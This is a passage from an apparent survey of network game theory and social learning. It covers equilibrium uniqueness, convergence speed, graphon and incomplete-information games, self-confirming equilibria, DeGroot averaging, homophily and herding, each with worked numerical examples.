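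Parise and Ozdaglar compare how strongly a player's own effort affects its marginal cost with how strongly the neighbours' total does. The own effect must be larger than the neighbours' effect multiplied by a number that describes the network. In the games above, where the own effect is 1 and the neighbours' effect is δ, this gives three possible conditions:

| δ must be below 1 divided by | Games it covers | Equilibrium | Continuous small adjustments | Everybody responds at once |
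|---|---|---|---|---|
| the spectral norm (on symmetric networks, the largest eigenvalue) | complements, substitutes and mixtures | unique | settle | settles |
| the largest total influence on any one player | complements, substitutes and mixtures | unique | settle | settles |
| the size of the lowest eigenvalue | substitutes on symmetric networks | unique | settle | may cycle |

The second condition is new and helps on networks where influence runs mostly one way. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with a trend-setter, who influences the others much more than they influence anyone. The condition on the spectral norm guarantees a unique equilibrium for δ up to 0.57, and the condition on the largest total influence guarantees one up to 0.83.

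When a game has no potential, players who take turns adjusting may never reach equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar take four players who all affect each other. Three of them choose 1 minus half of the others' total, but player 1 chooses 1 plus 1.5 times the others' total. The only equilibrium is about 1.53 for player 1 and 0.12 for each of the rest, and continuous small adjustments lead to it. But if they all start at 0 and take turns, player 1 chooses 1, and the others choose 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Player 1 then goes up to 2.31, so the others drop to 0, player 1 returns to 1, and the cycle starts again.

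The same method covers games in which actions are neither complements nor substitutes throughout. In a race between two players, each may try harder as the rival speeds up, then ease off if the rival gets too far ahead. Parise and Ozdaglar's conditions are sufficient for a unique equilibrium but can be much stricter than necessary. In one such race, their condition guarantees uniqueness only while the strength of the rival's effect on effort is below 0.2, but the equilibrium stays unique up to about 0.49. Beyond that, there are two more equilibria, in each of which one player races and the other largely gives up.

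### How long it takes when players move in random order

Knowing that players will settle doesn't say when. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, studied the game with substitutes when one player, drawn at random, best-responds at each step. They proved that an equilibrium is stable if δ is below 1/|λ_min(S)|, where λ_min(S) is the lowest eigenvalue of the network that remains when only the active players and the links between them are kept. This assumes that each inactive player has more than enough from its neighbours. Close to a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks at each step by a factor of about

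1 − (1 + δλ_min(S))/n.

This is exponential convergence, but it becomes very slow as δ approaches the limit. On the ring of six, where everybody is active below δ = 0.5, the formula gives these times for the distance to shrink a thousandfold, counting six steps as one round:

| δ | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.40 | 34 |
| 0.49 | 345 |

Two networks can have the same eigenvalues and still differ in how fast play converges. Misiak and Dziubiński compared a star of five players with a ring of four plus a fifth player who has no links. Both have the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2, so a unique equilibrium is guaranteed on both when δ is below 0.5. In their simulations, convergence became much slower on the ring near 0.5, while the star had only a small slowdown at another value of δ. This is because the star's hub contributes nothing once δ reaches 0.25. The leaves have no links to each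 other, so they then stop affecting one another. On the ring, all four players stay active up to 0.5 and keep responding to their neighbors.

Another cause of delay is what Misiak and Dziubiński call a reshuffle. Suppose five players stand in a line, δ is 0.99, and players 2 and 4 happen to move first. Both choose 1, so player 3, between them, has no reason to contribute. Players 1 and 2 then slowly even out their efforts, as do players 4 and 5, until all four are close to 0.5. Only then do players 2 and 4 together provide slightly less than player 3 wants. Player 3 starts to contribute, players 2 and 4 cut back, and the line moves to its equilibrium, in which players 1, 3 and 5 choose 1 and the others 0. In 10,000 simulated runs on this line, about 21 per cent took this slow route.

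A simulation that stops once nobody wants to move by more than a tiny amount can therefore stop in the wrong place. Misiak and Dziubiński also joined many such lines so that each reshuffle sets off the next. They proved that for any δ between 0.618 and 1, the expected time until the set of active players stops changing can be arbitrarily long, depending on the network. In their simulations on random networks of 100 players, convergence was quick when δ was below 1/|λ_min| and often slow and irregular above it. Convergence can be slow even below that limit, as on the ring at δ = 0.49.

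### Networks too large to know

Nobody knows every link in a network of millions, and any prediction that depends on each link would be fragile. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, replace the list of links with a function called a graphon, which gives the strength of interaction, or the chance of a link, between any two types of player. In one example, a quarter of the players belong to one community and the rest to another. Two players have a link with probability 0.8 if they belong to the same community and 0.1 otherwise. If efforts are complements with strength 0.8, and each player responds to its neighbours' total effort divided by the population, the graphon's equilibrium effort is about 1.33 in the small community and 1.97 in the large one. Efforts in random networks of 16 players vary a good deal around these levels, but with 250 players they are almost predictable. Parise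 and Ozdaglar proved that the gap between efforts in the random networks and the graphon's equilibrium shrinks as the population grows. In a large population, a planner who knows only the graphon can therefore choose whom to support almost as well as one who sees every link. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) extends this to a planner who must estimate the graphon from a single observed network, and *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) reviews similar convergence results for games that unfold over time. If the players also know only the graphon, and all choose its equilibrium efforts, then in a large population none of them can expect to gain much by choosing differently.

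## Players who know only their own links: network games with incomplete information since 2010

Someone who knows only a graphon knows how likely links are, but not which ones exist. People often make decisions with only this kind of knowledge. For example, someone considering a flu vaccination can guess how many people they will meet that winter, but not who those people will be. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues built a general theory of such decisions in *Network Games* (2006, final version 2010), partly because the theory of known networks often allows too many equilibria to predict anything.

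### Two opposite equilibria on one star

In the best-shot game, a book that is easy to lend is worth 1 to anyone who buys or borrows it and costs the buyer c. On the six-player star, there is an equilibrium in which the hub buys and the leaves borrow, and another in which the leaves buy and the hub borrows. The hub earns less than the leaves in the first and more in the second. So even someone who knows the whole network can't tell from it whether well-connected players contribute more or less than others, or whether they are better off.

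Requiring an equilibrium to survive small mistakes, as in the work on public goods on known networks, does not solve the problem in general. Every player who doesn't buy would need at least two neighbours who do, which is impossible on the complete graph because at most one player buys there in equilibrium.

The effect of a new link is just as hard to predict. Galeotti and colleagues consider twelve players in two separate stars, each with one hub and five leaves. If both hubs buy, total payoff is 12 − 2c. Adding a link between one hub and a leaf of the other star doesn't change this, because both hubs can go on buying. If the new link joins the two hubs instead, they can't both buy in equilibrium, since each would rather borrow from the other. Either one hub and the other hub's five leaves buy, or all ten leaves buy.

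| Link added | Who buys | Total payoff | With c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | both hubs | 12 − 2c | 11.1 |
| Hub to a leaf of the other star | both hubs | 12 − 2c | 11.1 |
| Hub to hub | one hub and five leaves | 12 − 6c | 9.3 |
| Hub to hub | ten leaves | 12 − 10c | 7.5 |

### Knowing only how many neighbours one has

When each player knows only her own degree and has beliefs about her neighbours' degrees, a strategy specifies what she does at each possible degree. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response at every degree, given her beliefs and the other players' strategies. Galeotti and colleagues look for symmetric equilibria, in which players with the same degree behave alike.

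Let q be the probability that any one neighbour buys the book, and suppose that neighbours' degrees are independent of each other and of the player's own. A player with k neighbours then has nobody to borrow from with probability (1 − q)^k. Buying pays 1 − c for certain, and not buying pays 1 − (1 − q)^k on average, so she should buy if

(1 − q)^k > c.

The left side falls as k rises, so if buying is worthwhile for someone with three neighbours, it is also worthwhile for someone with two. Every symmetric equilibrium therefore has a threshold degree. Players below it buy, players above it don't, and players exactly at it may randomise. There is only one such equilibrium, because a higher threshold would raise q and make buying less attractive to the players who would have to start buying.

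The hub of a star has many neighbours, so it expects to be able to borrow and doesn't buy. The game has two equilibria when players know the whole star, but only the one in which the leaves buy remains when they know only their own links.

Galeotti and colleagues work through a case with c = 25/64, or about 0.39. When half of all neighbours have one link and half have two, players with one link buy and players with two don't, so the probability q that a neighbour buys is 1/2. In a denser network, where half of all neighbours have two links and half have three, players with two links buy with probability 3/4 and players with three never buy, so q falls to 3/8. The expected payoff of players with two links falls from 0.75 to 0.61, even though they are now more willing to buy, because each neighbour has more people to borrow from and is less likely to own the book.

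With complements, the pattern reverses. Suppose a player who joins some activity earns α for each neighbour who joins, minus a cost c, and a player who stays out earns nothing. If players know the network, and it consists of a triangle and a separate group of four, either group may join while the other stays out. If players know only their own degree, those with more neighbours expect more of them to join, so participation never falls as degree rises. A denser network also raises the chance that a neighbour joins. For every equilibrium on the sparser network, there is one on the denser network in which players at each degree are at least as likely to join.

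These results extend to games in which players choose amounts, provided that an extra neighbour who does nothing does not change a player's payoff. With independent degrees, actions then fall with degree under strict substitutes and rise with degree under strict complements. If a neighbour's action benefits a player, those with more neighbours earn at least as much in both kinds of game, because a player with four neighbours can do what she would have done with three, and the fourth can only help. If neighbours' actions do harm, well-connected players earn less.

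The proviso about the extra neighbour matters for vaccination. *Externalities Aggregation in Network Games* (Feri and Pin, 2020) includes a model in which an unvaccinated person stays healthy only if all her neighbours are vaccinated, so an extra neighbour who does nothing makes her worse off. If 80 per cent of neighbours are vaccinated, an unvaccinated person with one neighbour stays healthy with probability 0.8, and one with five neighbours with probability 0.33. At a vaccination cost of 0.45, the first does better without the vaccine and the second does better with it. Vaccination therefore rises with degree, even though this is a game of substitutes, in which a person has less reason to get vaccinated when her neighbours are. A health authority that sees well-connected people getting vaccinated more often can't conclude that people copy their neighbours.

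### Does ignorance sharpen the prediction?

Economists already knew from other games that a little uncertainty can eliminate all but one of several equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz had objected that the surviving equilibrium depends on what the players are uncertain about. Galeotti and colleagues reply that in network games there is a natural assumption about this, since people usually know how many contacts they have but little about other people's contacts.

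With substitutes and independent degrees, the prediction becomes unique. With complements it becomes more orderly, but there can still be several equilibria. Suppose that neighbours have one, two, three or four links with equal probability, α is 1 and c is 1.4. Nobody joining is an equilibrium. If everybody with at least three links joins, half of all neighbours do, so a player with three links expects to earn 1.5 before costs, and joins, while a player with two expects 1 and stays out. If everybody with at least two links joins, three quarters of neighbours do, so a player with two links expects 1.5 and joins. All three are equilibria, and knowing less about the network doesn't help players choose among them.

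The independence of degrees is just as important. If players know that the network is a star, they can tell from their own degree whether they are the hub, and the equilibrium in which only the hub buys is possible again. Galeotti and colleagues give a similar example with complements, in which people have links only to others of the same degree. Players with different degrees then don't affect each other, so those with three links may all join while those with four all stay out.

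A unique prediction can also be a poor outcome. Suppose the six players know only their degrees and believe that each pair has a link with probability one half. With c = 0.45, buying the book pays 0.55. If everybody with at most two links buys, a player who doesn't buy can borrow with probability 0.31 if she has one link, 0.49 if she has two and 0.61 if she has three. Players with one or two links should therefore buy and those with three or more should not, so the rule is an equilibrium, and it is the only symmetric one. What happens then depends on the network that actually forms:

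| Graph | Who buys | Total payoff | Highest total in an equilibrium with a known network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | all six | 3.30 | 5.10 |
| Star | the five leaves | 3.75 | 5.55 |
| Complete | nobody | 0 | 5.55 |

Only the outcome on the star would be a Nash equilibrium if the players knew the graph. On the ring everybody regrets buying, and on the complete graph everybody regrets not buying. The complete graph forms only once in 32,768 times, but players with these beliefs often regret their choices. A player with two links buys the book although 49 per cent of the time she could have borrowed it, and a player with three links ends up without it 39 per cent of the time. We therefore shouldn't expect the Bayes-Nash equilibrium to last once the players have discovered the network.

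In *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014) simulated a best-shot game on random networks of up to 10,000 players. Half of the players started by contributing, and in each round a random tenth of the players best-responded to their neighbours' last choices. The population always settled in a Nash equilibrium. Contributions generally fell with degree, as the theory predicts, but gradually and without a clear threshold. When they fixed the actions of players above and below the predicted threshold and let only those at the threshold adjust, play never reached a Nash equilibrium.

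How players adjusted mattered even more. When they copied neighbours who had earned more, everybody stopped contributing, because a free rider with a contributing neighbour always earns more than that neighbour. That outcome is not an equilibrium, since a player surrounded by free riders would do better to contribute.

Clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other, also changes the calculation. In the six-player example, a player with two links would have a 53 per cent chance of being able to borrow if her neighbours' degrees were independent. The correct figure is 49 per cent, because her neighbours may be linked to each other, in which case both have more neighbours and are less likely to buy. If c were 0.49, this difference would decide whether she buys. Galeotti and colleagues left clustering to later research.

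Giving players a little more knowledge doesn't always make their behaviour easier to predict. In another example by Galeotti and colleagues, a game of complements, everybody has one or two links and also knows how many links each neighbour has. A player who acts alone loses 1, a player who acts with one neighbour gets 1, and a player who stays out while one neighbour acts gets 0.5. In one equilibrium, pairs of people linked only to each other act and everybody else stays out. Some players with one link then act, while nobody with two links does, even though neighbours' degrees are independent. Players who knew only their own degree couldn't coordinate like this, because they couldn't tell whether they belonged to such a pair. Galeotti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which actions rise with degree still exists when players know their neighbours' degrees, but it may no longer be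 the only kind.

### What a player's own links reveal about the rest

In these models, all players know the process that generated the network. If they are unsure about that process too, they can learn about it from their own links. In *Games Under Network Uncertainty*, by Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas (2023), players start with beliefs about whole networks, see exactly whom they are linked to, and update by Bayes' rule. The expanded version, by Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues (2024), allows some players to see further into the network than others.

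Players choose efforts that are complements, with the payoffs used for known networks. Player i's best response is now

x_i = 1 + δ Σ_j g_ij E_i[x_j],

where E_i is what player i expects on the basis of what she has seen. If δ is below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.2 for six players, there is exactly one equilibrium. As with a known network, effort is a weighted count of the walks that start at the player, but the walks are now expected ones. Player i must also allow for what others know. If she knows the whole network but her neighbour doesn't, what counts for her is the number of walks her neighbour expects.

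The main example of Chaudhuri and colleagues is a random network that may be sparse or dense. For six players and δ = 0.1, suppose that each pair has a link with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and that the players think both densities equally likely before they see their own links. A player with one link then thinks the dense network only 1.5 per cent likely, and a player with five links thinks it 99.9 per cent likely. Their efforts are as follows:

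| Links | Effort if players know the density is 0.2 | Effort if they don't know the density | Effort if they know it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.122 | 1.126 | 1.172 |
| 3 | 1.366 | 1.486 | 1.517 |
| 5 | 1.610 | 1.855 | 1.862 |
| Gap between 5 links and 1 | 0.488 | 0.729 | 0.690 |

Players infer from their own number of links how many links others have, so those with few links expect little effort from others and those with many expect a lot. Uncertainty about the density therefore drives their efforts further apart than they would be if either density were known. Although everyone reasons correctly from what they see, players with few links tend to underestimate how much others' efforts reinforce each other, and players with many links tend to overestimate it. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues construct beliefs under which some players with more links exert less effort.

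A player who knows the entire network may still choose differently than she would if everybody knew it. Suppose the six players know that the network has a core, whose members have links to everybody, and a periphery, whose members have links only to the core. All 58 such networks are equally likely, and the star forms. A leaf sees that she has only one link, so she knows the network is a star. The hub sees only that she has links to everybody, which is true in 27 of the networks, including the complete graph. With δ = 0.1, the hub chooses an effort of 1.83 instead of the 1.58 she would choose on a known star. The leaves choose 1.18 instead of 1.16, because they know that the hub can't tell she is on a star and will make more effort. If the complete graph forms instead, the players can't tell that nobody is on the periphery, so they choose 1.83 instead of 2.

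Telling one player about the network can change what the others do. Chaudhuri and colleagues suppose that all networks are equally likely, that one player learns the actual one, and that everybody knows who that player is. The others expect an uninformed neighbour to assume that they have n/2 links, but an informed neighbour knows their real number. A player with fewer than n/2 links therefore expects less effort from an informed neighbour than from an uninformed one, and makes less effort herself. A planner who wants as much effort as possible may do best to inform a player who has no links.

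Players who can watch their neighbours and adjust don't need this reasoning, because repeated best responses lead them to the equilibrium for a known network as long as δ is within the same limit. In the star example, the hub and leaves come within 0.002 of their equilibrium actions of 1.58 and 1.16 after three rounds. The calculation with beliefs matters when players have to decide once, can't see what their neighbours do, or have links that keep changing.

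### Villages and the laboratory

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi found in 2018 that people in Indian villages typically know only who their immediate neighbours are. This supports models in which people see little beyond their own links, even in small communities. It doesn't show what people infer from their own links about the rest of the network. In the model of Breza and her co-authors, they infer nothing, so people with few links and people with many have the same beliefs about everyone else. Chaudhuri and colleagues disagree on this point.

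*Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects played games on random networks. The experimenters varied whether actions were substitutes or complements, and whether subjects had complete or incomplete information about the network. This makes it possible to compare complete and incomplete information both in games where the theory predicts a single outcome and in games where it predicts several.

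Charness and colleagues found that subjects behaved much as the theory predicts when the equilibrium was unique. When there were several, the network's connectivity, its clustering and the players' degrees helped to predict what informed subjects did. Subjects were strongly drawn to outcomes with a high total payoff, but would settle for most of the available profit if this reduced their risk of a loss. With complete information, they typically coordinated on a demanding but efficient equilibrium, but uncertainty about the network made this considerably harder.

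In games of substitutes, incomplete information leads to a unique equilibrium, which predicts fairly well how people act. In games of complements, several equilibria remain, and people who know less about the network may be less likely to reach the best one. Higher-order beliefs may be one reason, since someone taking a risk needs to be confident that others will take it too, and the others have the same doubt.

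### Players who see only what they earn

All the players so far understand that they are in a network and know how others are likely to behave. Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2018), in *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games*, assume much less. Their example is a social media platform on which people decide how much to post. A user notices how popular her posts make her, but may not know whose reactions count or even that a network is involved. If x_i is the combined effect of the other users on her, user i's payoff from posting an amount a_i is

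α a_i − ½a_i² + x_i a_i,

and her best response is α + x_i, or 0 if that is negative. She sees only her payoff. If she posts anything at all, she can work out x_i, because it is the only unknown in the formula. If she posts nothing, her payoff is 0 whatever x_i is, and she learns nothing.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, all players best-respond to their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, since players' beliefs in it are correct. But a user who wrongly believes that the others would make posting unpleasant stays silent, and so doesn't find out that she is wrong. The active users must be best-responding to each other's actual behaviour, but any group of users who think posting might hurt them may be silent.

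Battigalli and colleagues give an example with four users in which α is 0.1 and each influence adds 0.2 times the other user's activity. It has one Nash equilibrium, in which everyone posts, and 16 self-confirming equilibria, one for each possible set of active users. In the game of substitutes with six players and δ = 0.1 on the ring, star or complete graph, everybody contributes in the only Nash equilibrium. But if each player thinks it possible that her neighbours already provide all she wants, there are 2^6 = 64 self-confirming equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes.

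Players can also fall into such a trap after starting out active. In a second network with the same α, users 2 and 4 each reduce user 3's return from posting by 0.2 times their own activity, while the other influences are positive. Suppose users 2 and 4 begin with high expectations and post 0.3 each. User 3, who has posted 0.1, finds that x₃ is −0.12 and stops. User 2 gradually settles at 0.15, and users 1 and 4 at 0.125. User 3 would now do best to post 0.045, but stays silent, still believing that x₃ is −0.12. Under this learning rule, in which users expect next time what they last observed, nobody who has stopped ever starts again.

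The trap disappears if no possible belief would make a player want to be inactive. This is true of the games of complements on known networks, because neighbours can only add to the return on effort, and there the only self-confirming equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. But being active is not always enough to learn the truth. If a user also benefits from the popularity of the platform as a whole, her payoff has two unknowns. She may overestimate what her neighbours contribute to the value of her posts, underestimate the general benefit by a matching amount, and never notice either error.

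In the simpler game, one mistake is enough to correct a false belief. If user 3 accidentally posts 0.01, she earns 0.0004 and can work out that x₃ is now −0.055. She then posts 0.045, the others respond, and all four move to the Nash equilibrium, in which user 3 posts about 0.04.

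## Learning a fact from neighbours: averaging, herding and who is heard

A user who has wrongly fallen silent can discover her error by posting once, but many facts are harder to check. A farmer who wonders whether a new crop will be profitable has one noisy hint from her own field, and her neighbours have others. Whether they all learn the truth depends on how they combine these hints and whose hints they hear.

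### Averaging and its speed

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot analysed a simple rule in which everybody repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) credits him with bringing the standard theory of Markov processes to social questions. A Markov process is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state.

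Suppose the six players have opinions between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the crop will pay. Each gives half the weight to her own opinion and splits the other half equally among her neighbours:

x_i(t+1) = ½ x_i(t) + ½ × (1/d_i) Σ_j g_ij x_j(t),

where d_i is her degree. On a connected graph, this always ends in agreement. The highest opinion can't rise and the lowest can't fall. As long as opinions differ, somebody with the highest opinion has a neighbour with a lower one and comes down. The weight on one's own opinion is there to prevent cycles. Without it, if players on the ring started with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, they would swap opinions for ever.

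The weights form a matrix, W = ½I + ½D⁻¹G. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, which corresponds to agreement, since averaging leaves opinions unchanged when everybody agrees. Each other eigenvector is a pattern of opinions that shrinks because it is multiplied by its eigenvalue in every round. In the long run, disagreement shrinks at the rate of the slowest pattern, whose eigenvalue is the second largest, λ₂.

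On the complete graph, take a pattern that sums to zero. The other five players' average is −x/5 for a player with opinion x, so her new opinion is ½x − x/10 = 0.4x. On the star, the slowest patterns have the hub at 0 and the leaves summing to zero, and each leaf then halves its distance from the hub. On the ring, the largest adjacency eigenvalue below 2 is 1. Dividing it by the two neighbours gives ½, and the weight on one's own opinion turns this into ½ + ¼ = 0.75. Cutting disagreement a hundredfold takes about ln 100 / ln(1/λ₂) rounds:

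| Graph | λ₂, 6 players | Rounds, 6 players | λ₂, 100 players | Rounds, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.75 | 16 | 0.999 | 4,665 |
| Star | 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Complete | 0.4 | 5 | 0.495 | 7 |

With six players, the ring and the star have the same algebraic connectivity, but the star is more than twice as fast here. Algebraic connectivity describes players who add up their differences from their neighbours, but the players here average them.

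### Averaging as a game, and Ellison's result reversed

Averaging can also be a best response. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, study a game in which a player's cost is half the sum of the squared differences between her opinion and her neighbours' opinions. The neighbours' average minimises this cost, so a player who puts half the weight on her own opinion and half on that average moves halfway to her best response. Any opinion that everybody shares is a Nash equilibrium, so this is a coordination game with infinitely many possible conventions.

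In Ellison's coordination game with two actions, the ring was fast and the complete graph extremely slow. Here the order is reversed, because as the number of players n grows, the number of rounds stays bounded on the complete graph but grows like n² on the ring. Ghaderi and Srikant attribute the reversal to how a common choice spreads. With two actions, a new convention takes hold only after enough players make mistakes. One mistake is enough on a ring of 100 players, while 40 are needed on the complete graph.

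When players average their neighbours' opinions, every change in a neighbour's opinion shifts a player's own a little, so she doesn't need a minimum number of neighbours to move before she responds. The players have no wrong convention to escape and only need to mix the opinions they started with. On the complete graph, each player hears everybody's opinion in the first round. On the ring, she hears only two, which may be far from the average of all 100, and opinions from the opposite side reach her only after many rounds, diluted by repeated averaging.

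The complete graph loses much of this advantage if one player never changes her mind. All the others then end up with her opinion, whatever they believed at first. With 100 players and the same half weight on one's own opinion, closing 99 per cent of the gap to her opinion takes about 900 rounds on the complete graph, where she is one of the 99 voices each player hears, about 19,000 on the ring, and seven on a star with her at the hub. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) introduces approximate versions of averaging to look for a simple rule that withstands such players.

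### When a crowd of averagers is right

Agreement is useful to the farmers only if they agree on something close to the truth. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) assume that each person's starting opinion is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. The final opinion is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each person's influence. A person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to her, each weighted by the attention they pay her. If links go both ways and people listen equally to all their neighbours, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours.

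On the ring and the complete graph, all players therefore have the same influence. On the star the hub has half of the total, however many leaves there are. If each starting opinion has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, the final opinion has these typical errors:

| Players | Ring or complete graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its final opinion converges to the truth. They proved that a society is wise exactly when the influence of its most influential person shrinks to zero. When people pay equal attention to all their neighbours, the society is wise if nobody keeps a fixed share of all links as the network grows.

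Outsized influence can be hard to spot when attention is unequal. Suppose everyone except the leader gives 99 per cent of the weight to her own opinion and 1 per cent to the leader's, while the leader gives 99 per cent to her own and 1 per cent to everyone else's combined. The leader still has half of all the influence, because influence depends on the attention a person receives relative to the attention she gives.

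A person can have most of the influence in a group even if only one other person listens to her directly. Suppose people stand in a line, and each gives three quarters of the weight to the person before her and a quarter to the person after her. The first person has nobody before her, so she gives that three quarters to herself. In a long line, she has about two thirds of all the influence.

Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention than they give, which rules out the leader, and they must give at least some minimum of attention to the rest of society, which rules out the line.

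How fast people agree does not determine whether they are right. If everybody copies one person, they agree at once and are wrong whenever she is. Agreement takes very long but is accurate if each person gives nearly all the weight to their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over everyone else's.

Golub and Jackson call these learners naive because they count the same evidence repeatedly. In the first round, averaging can match Bayesian updating if errors are normally distributed and each opinion is weighted by its precision. From the second round on, neighbours' opinions already reflect the learner's own and one another's, but averagers don't adjust for this. In a large society where nobody has outsized influence, opinions still end up close to the truth.

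### Groups that mostly talk to themselves

People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, asked how this affects the speed of averaging. In their simplest model, a population consists of m groups of equal size. Two people have a link with probability p_s if they belong to the same group and p_d if they don't. If p is the average of these probabilities over all pairs, homophily is

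h = (p_s − p_d) / (m p),

which is 0 if people ignore groups when making friends and 1 if they have no friends outside their own. In a population of n people, the time until disagreement falls to the order of 1/n is about log n / log(1/h), and this estimate is correct to within a factor of two.

Among 1,000 people in two equal groups, with p_s = 0.09 and p_d = 0.01, a typical person has 45 friends in her own group and five in the other, so h is 0.8. If each person adopts the average opinion of her friends, then after one round nearly everybody in a group holds about the same opinion, made up of 90 per cent of the group's own average and 10 per cent of the other's. The gap between the groups shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round, and the formula gives about 31 rounds, compared with 10 when h is 0.5. Doubling everybody's number of friends in the same proportions doesn't change the speed, because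 each group still has the same weight in each person's average. If an idea instead spread to anybody with at least one friend who had it, more links would speed it up and homophily wouldn't matter.

When groups are slow to agree with each other, discussion can temporarily turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Golub and Jackson analyse a population that discusses a factual question and then votes, where everybody wants the right answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people belong to the larger of two groups. At the start, 44 per cent of the larger group and 84 per cent of the smaller group have the right answer, so without discussion 60 per cent of the population would vote correctly. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the larger group's friends are in the smaller group, and 7.5 per cent of the smaller group's friends are in the larger one. After one round of discussion, average support for the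 right answer in the larger group is 0.46, so nearly all its members vote for the wrong answer, which wins. The wrong answer would still win after three rounds, but after four the larger group's average passes one half and everybody votes correctly.

One motivating example is the partisan gap in beliefs about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In an October 2004 poll, 47 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats believed it did. In March 2006 the figures were 41 and 7 per cent. Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, could produce such a persistent gap, but the polls alone can't separate it from other causes, such as a wish to justify a policy.

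### Players who reason about what they see

A Bayesian allows for where her neighbours' opinions come from, but she may still not learn the truth. In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models in which people choose one after another and see all earlier choices, but not the private signals behind them. Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.7. If the first two people choose A, a third whose own signal favours B weighs two signals for A against her own and also chooses A. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her is in the same position and also chooses A. If the first two choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. The herd that eventually forms is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent, however many people join it.

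Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, let each person see only a randomly drawn set of earlier people. They proved that later people become almost certain to choose correctly if signals are sometimes arbitrarily strong and the probability of seeing somebody from the recent past approaches one. Accuracy keeps rising because somebody who sees one recent person can do as well as her by copying her, and better by following his own signal instead when it is strong enough.

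*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) points out that if infinitely many people see nobody beyond the first K people, they can't do better than K + 1 signals allow, their own and the K others. Averagers are easier to mislead than these Bayesians, because a small group can mislead them by getting some attention from everybody, even if it is nobody's only source.

When signals have limited strength, learning fails on most networks, including the one where everyone sees all the people before them. But Acemoglu and colleagues found random networks on which it succeeds. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) attributes this to "sacrificial lambs", people who see nobody and so act on their own signals. Their choices give later people fresh evidence. The lambs must be placed at random. If their places were fixed, an endless series of them would keep making mistakes, and a limited number would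 provide too little evidence. With random placement, each person's chance of being a lamb can fall towards zero while lambs keep appearing.

Learning in the long run may also be too slow to be useful. In *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019), people arrive in generations and see members of recent ones. Their predecessors' choices rest partly on the same earlier choices, so it is hard to tell how much independent evidence those choices reflect. Even a large new generation may add very little to what people know.

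Farmers can see their neighbours' harvests as well as their choices. In Bala and Goyal (1998), *Learning from Neighbours*, people choose repeatedly and use Bayes' rule to learn from their neighbours' results, but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. In a connected society, everybody ends up with the same payoff, but it may be lower than the best available.

Suppose a new crop succeeds with probability 0.6 each season, but farmers don't know whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.4. The old crop succeeds half the time. Infinitely many farmers stand in a line, and each sees her two neighbours and the same five farmers, called the "Royal Family". Every farmer thinks the new crop is 60 per cent likely to be better, so they all plant it.

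All five members of the family fail in the first season with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If this happens, an ordinary farmer sees five failures and at most three successes, her own and her neighbours'. Three successes cancel three of the failures, and each of the other two multiplies the odds that the new crop is better by 2/3. Her belief therefore falls from 60 per cent to at most 40 per cent, and she goes back to the old crop. Everybody else does the same, so nobody learns anything more about the new crop and the mistake is permanent, even though infinitely many farmers tried the better crop and about 60 per cent of them succeeded.

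Without the family, the society is certain to settle on the new crop, because some farmers along the line will never see enough failures to give it up, and their neighbours learn from their harvests. Extra links can therefore make everybody worse off.

People who see only their neighbours' choices and plan ahead may have a reason to hide what they know. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, studied players who each get one private signal about which of two actions is right, then choose repeatedly while watching their neighbours' choices. They call a network egalitarian if nobody watches more than d others and, whenever i watches j, a chain of at most L links of watching leads from j back to i. In any equilibrium on a connected egalitarian network, the probability that players learn the right action approaches one as the network grows, even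 if signals are weak.

Their argument is easiest to follow on an endless square grid where all players use the same strategy:

1. Players who are never exactly indifferent can't disagree for ever, so all settle on the same action.
2. By some time T, any given player has almost certainly settled.
3. Two players more than 2T links apart have no information in common at time T. Given the truth, their choices are independent, and yet they are almost always the same.
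4. Independent choices can almost always match only if each is nearly certain, given the truth. Since signals are informative, the action they nearly always choose is the right one.

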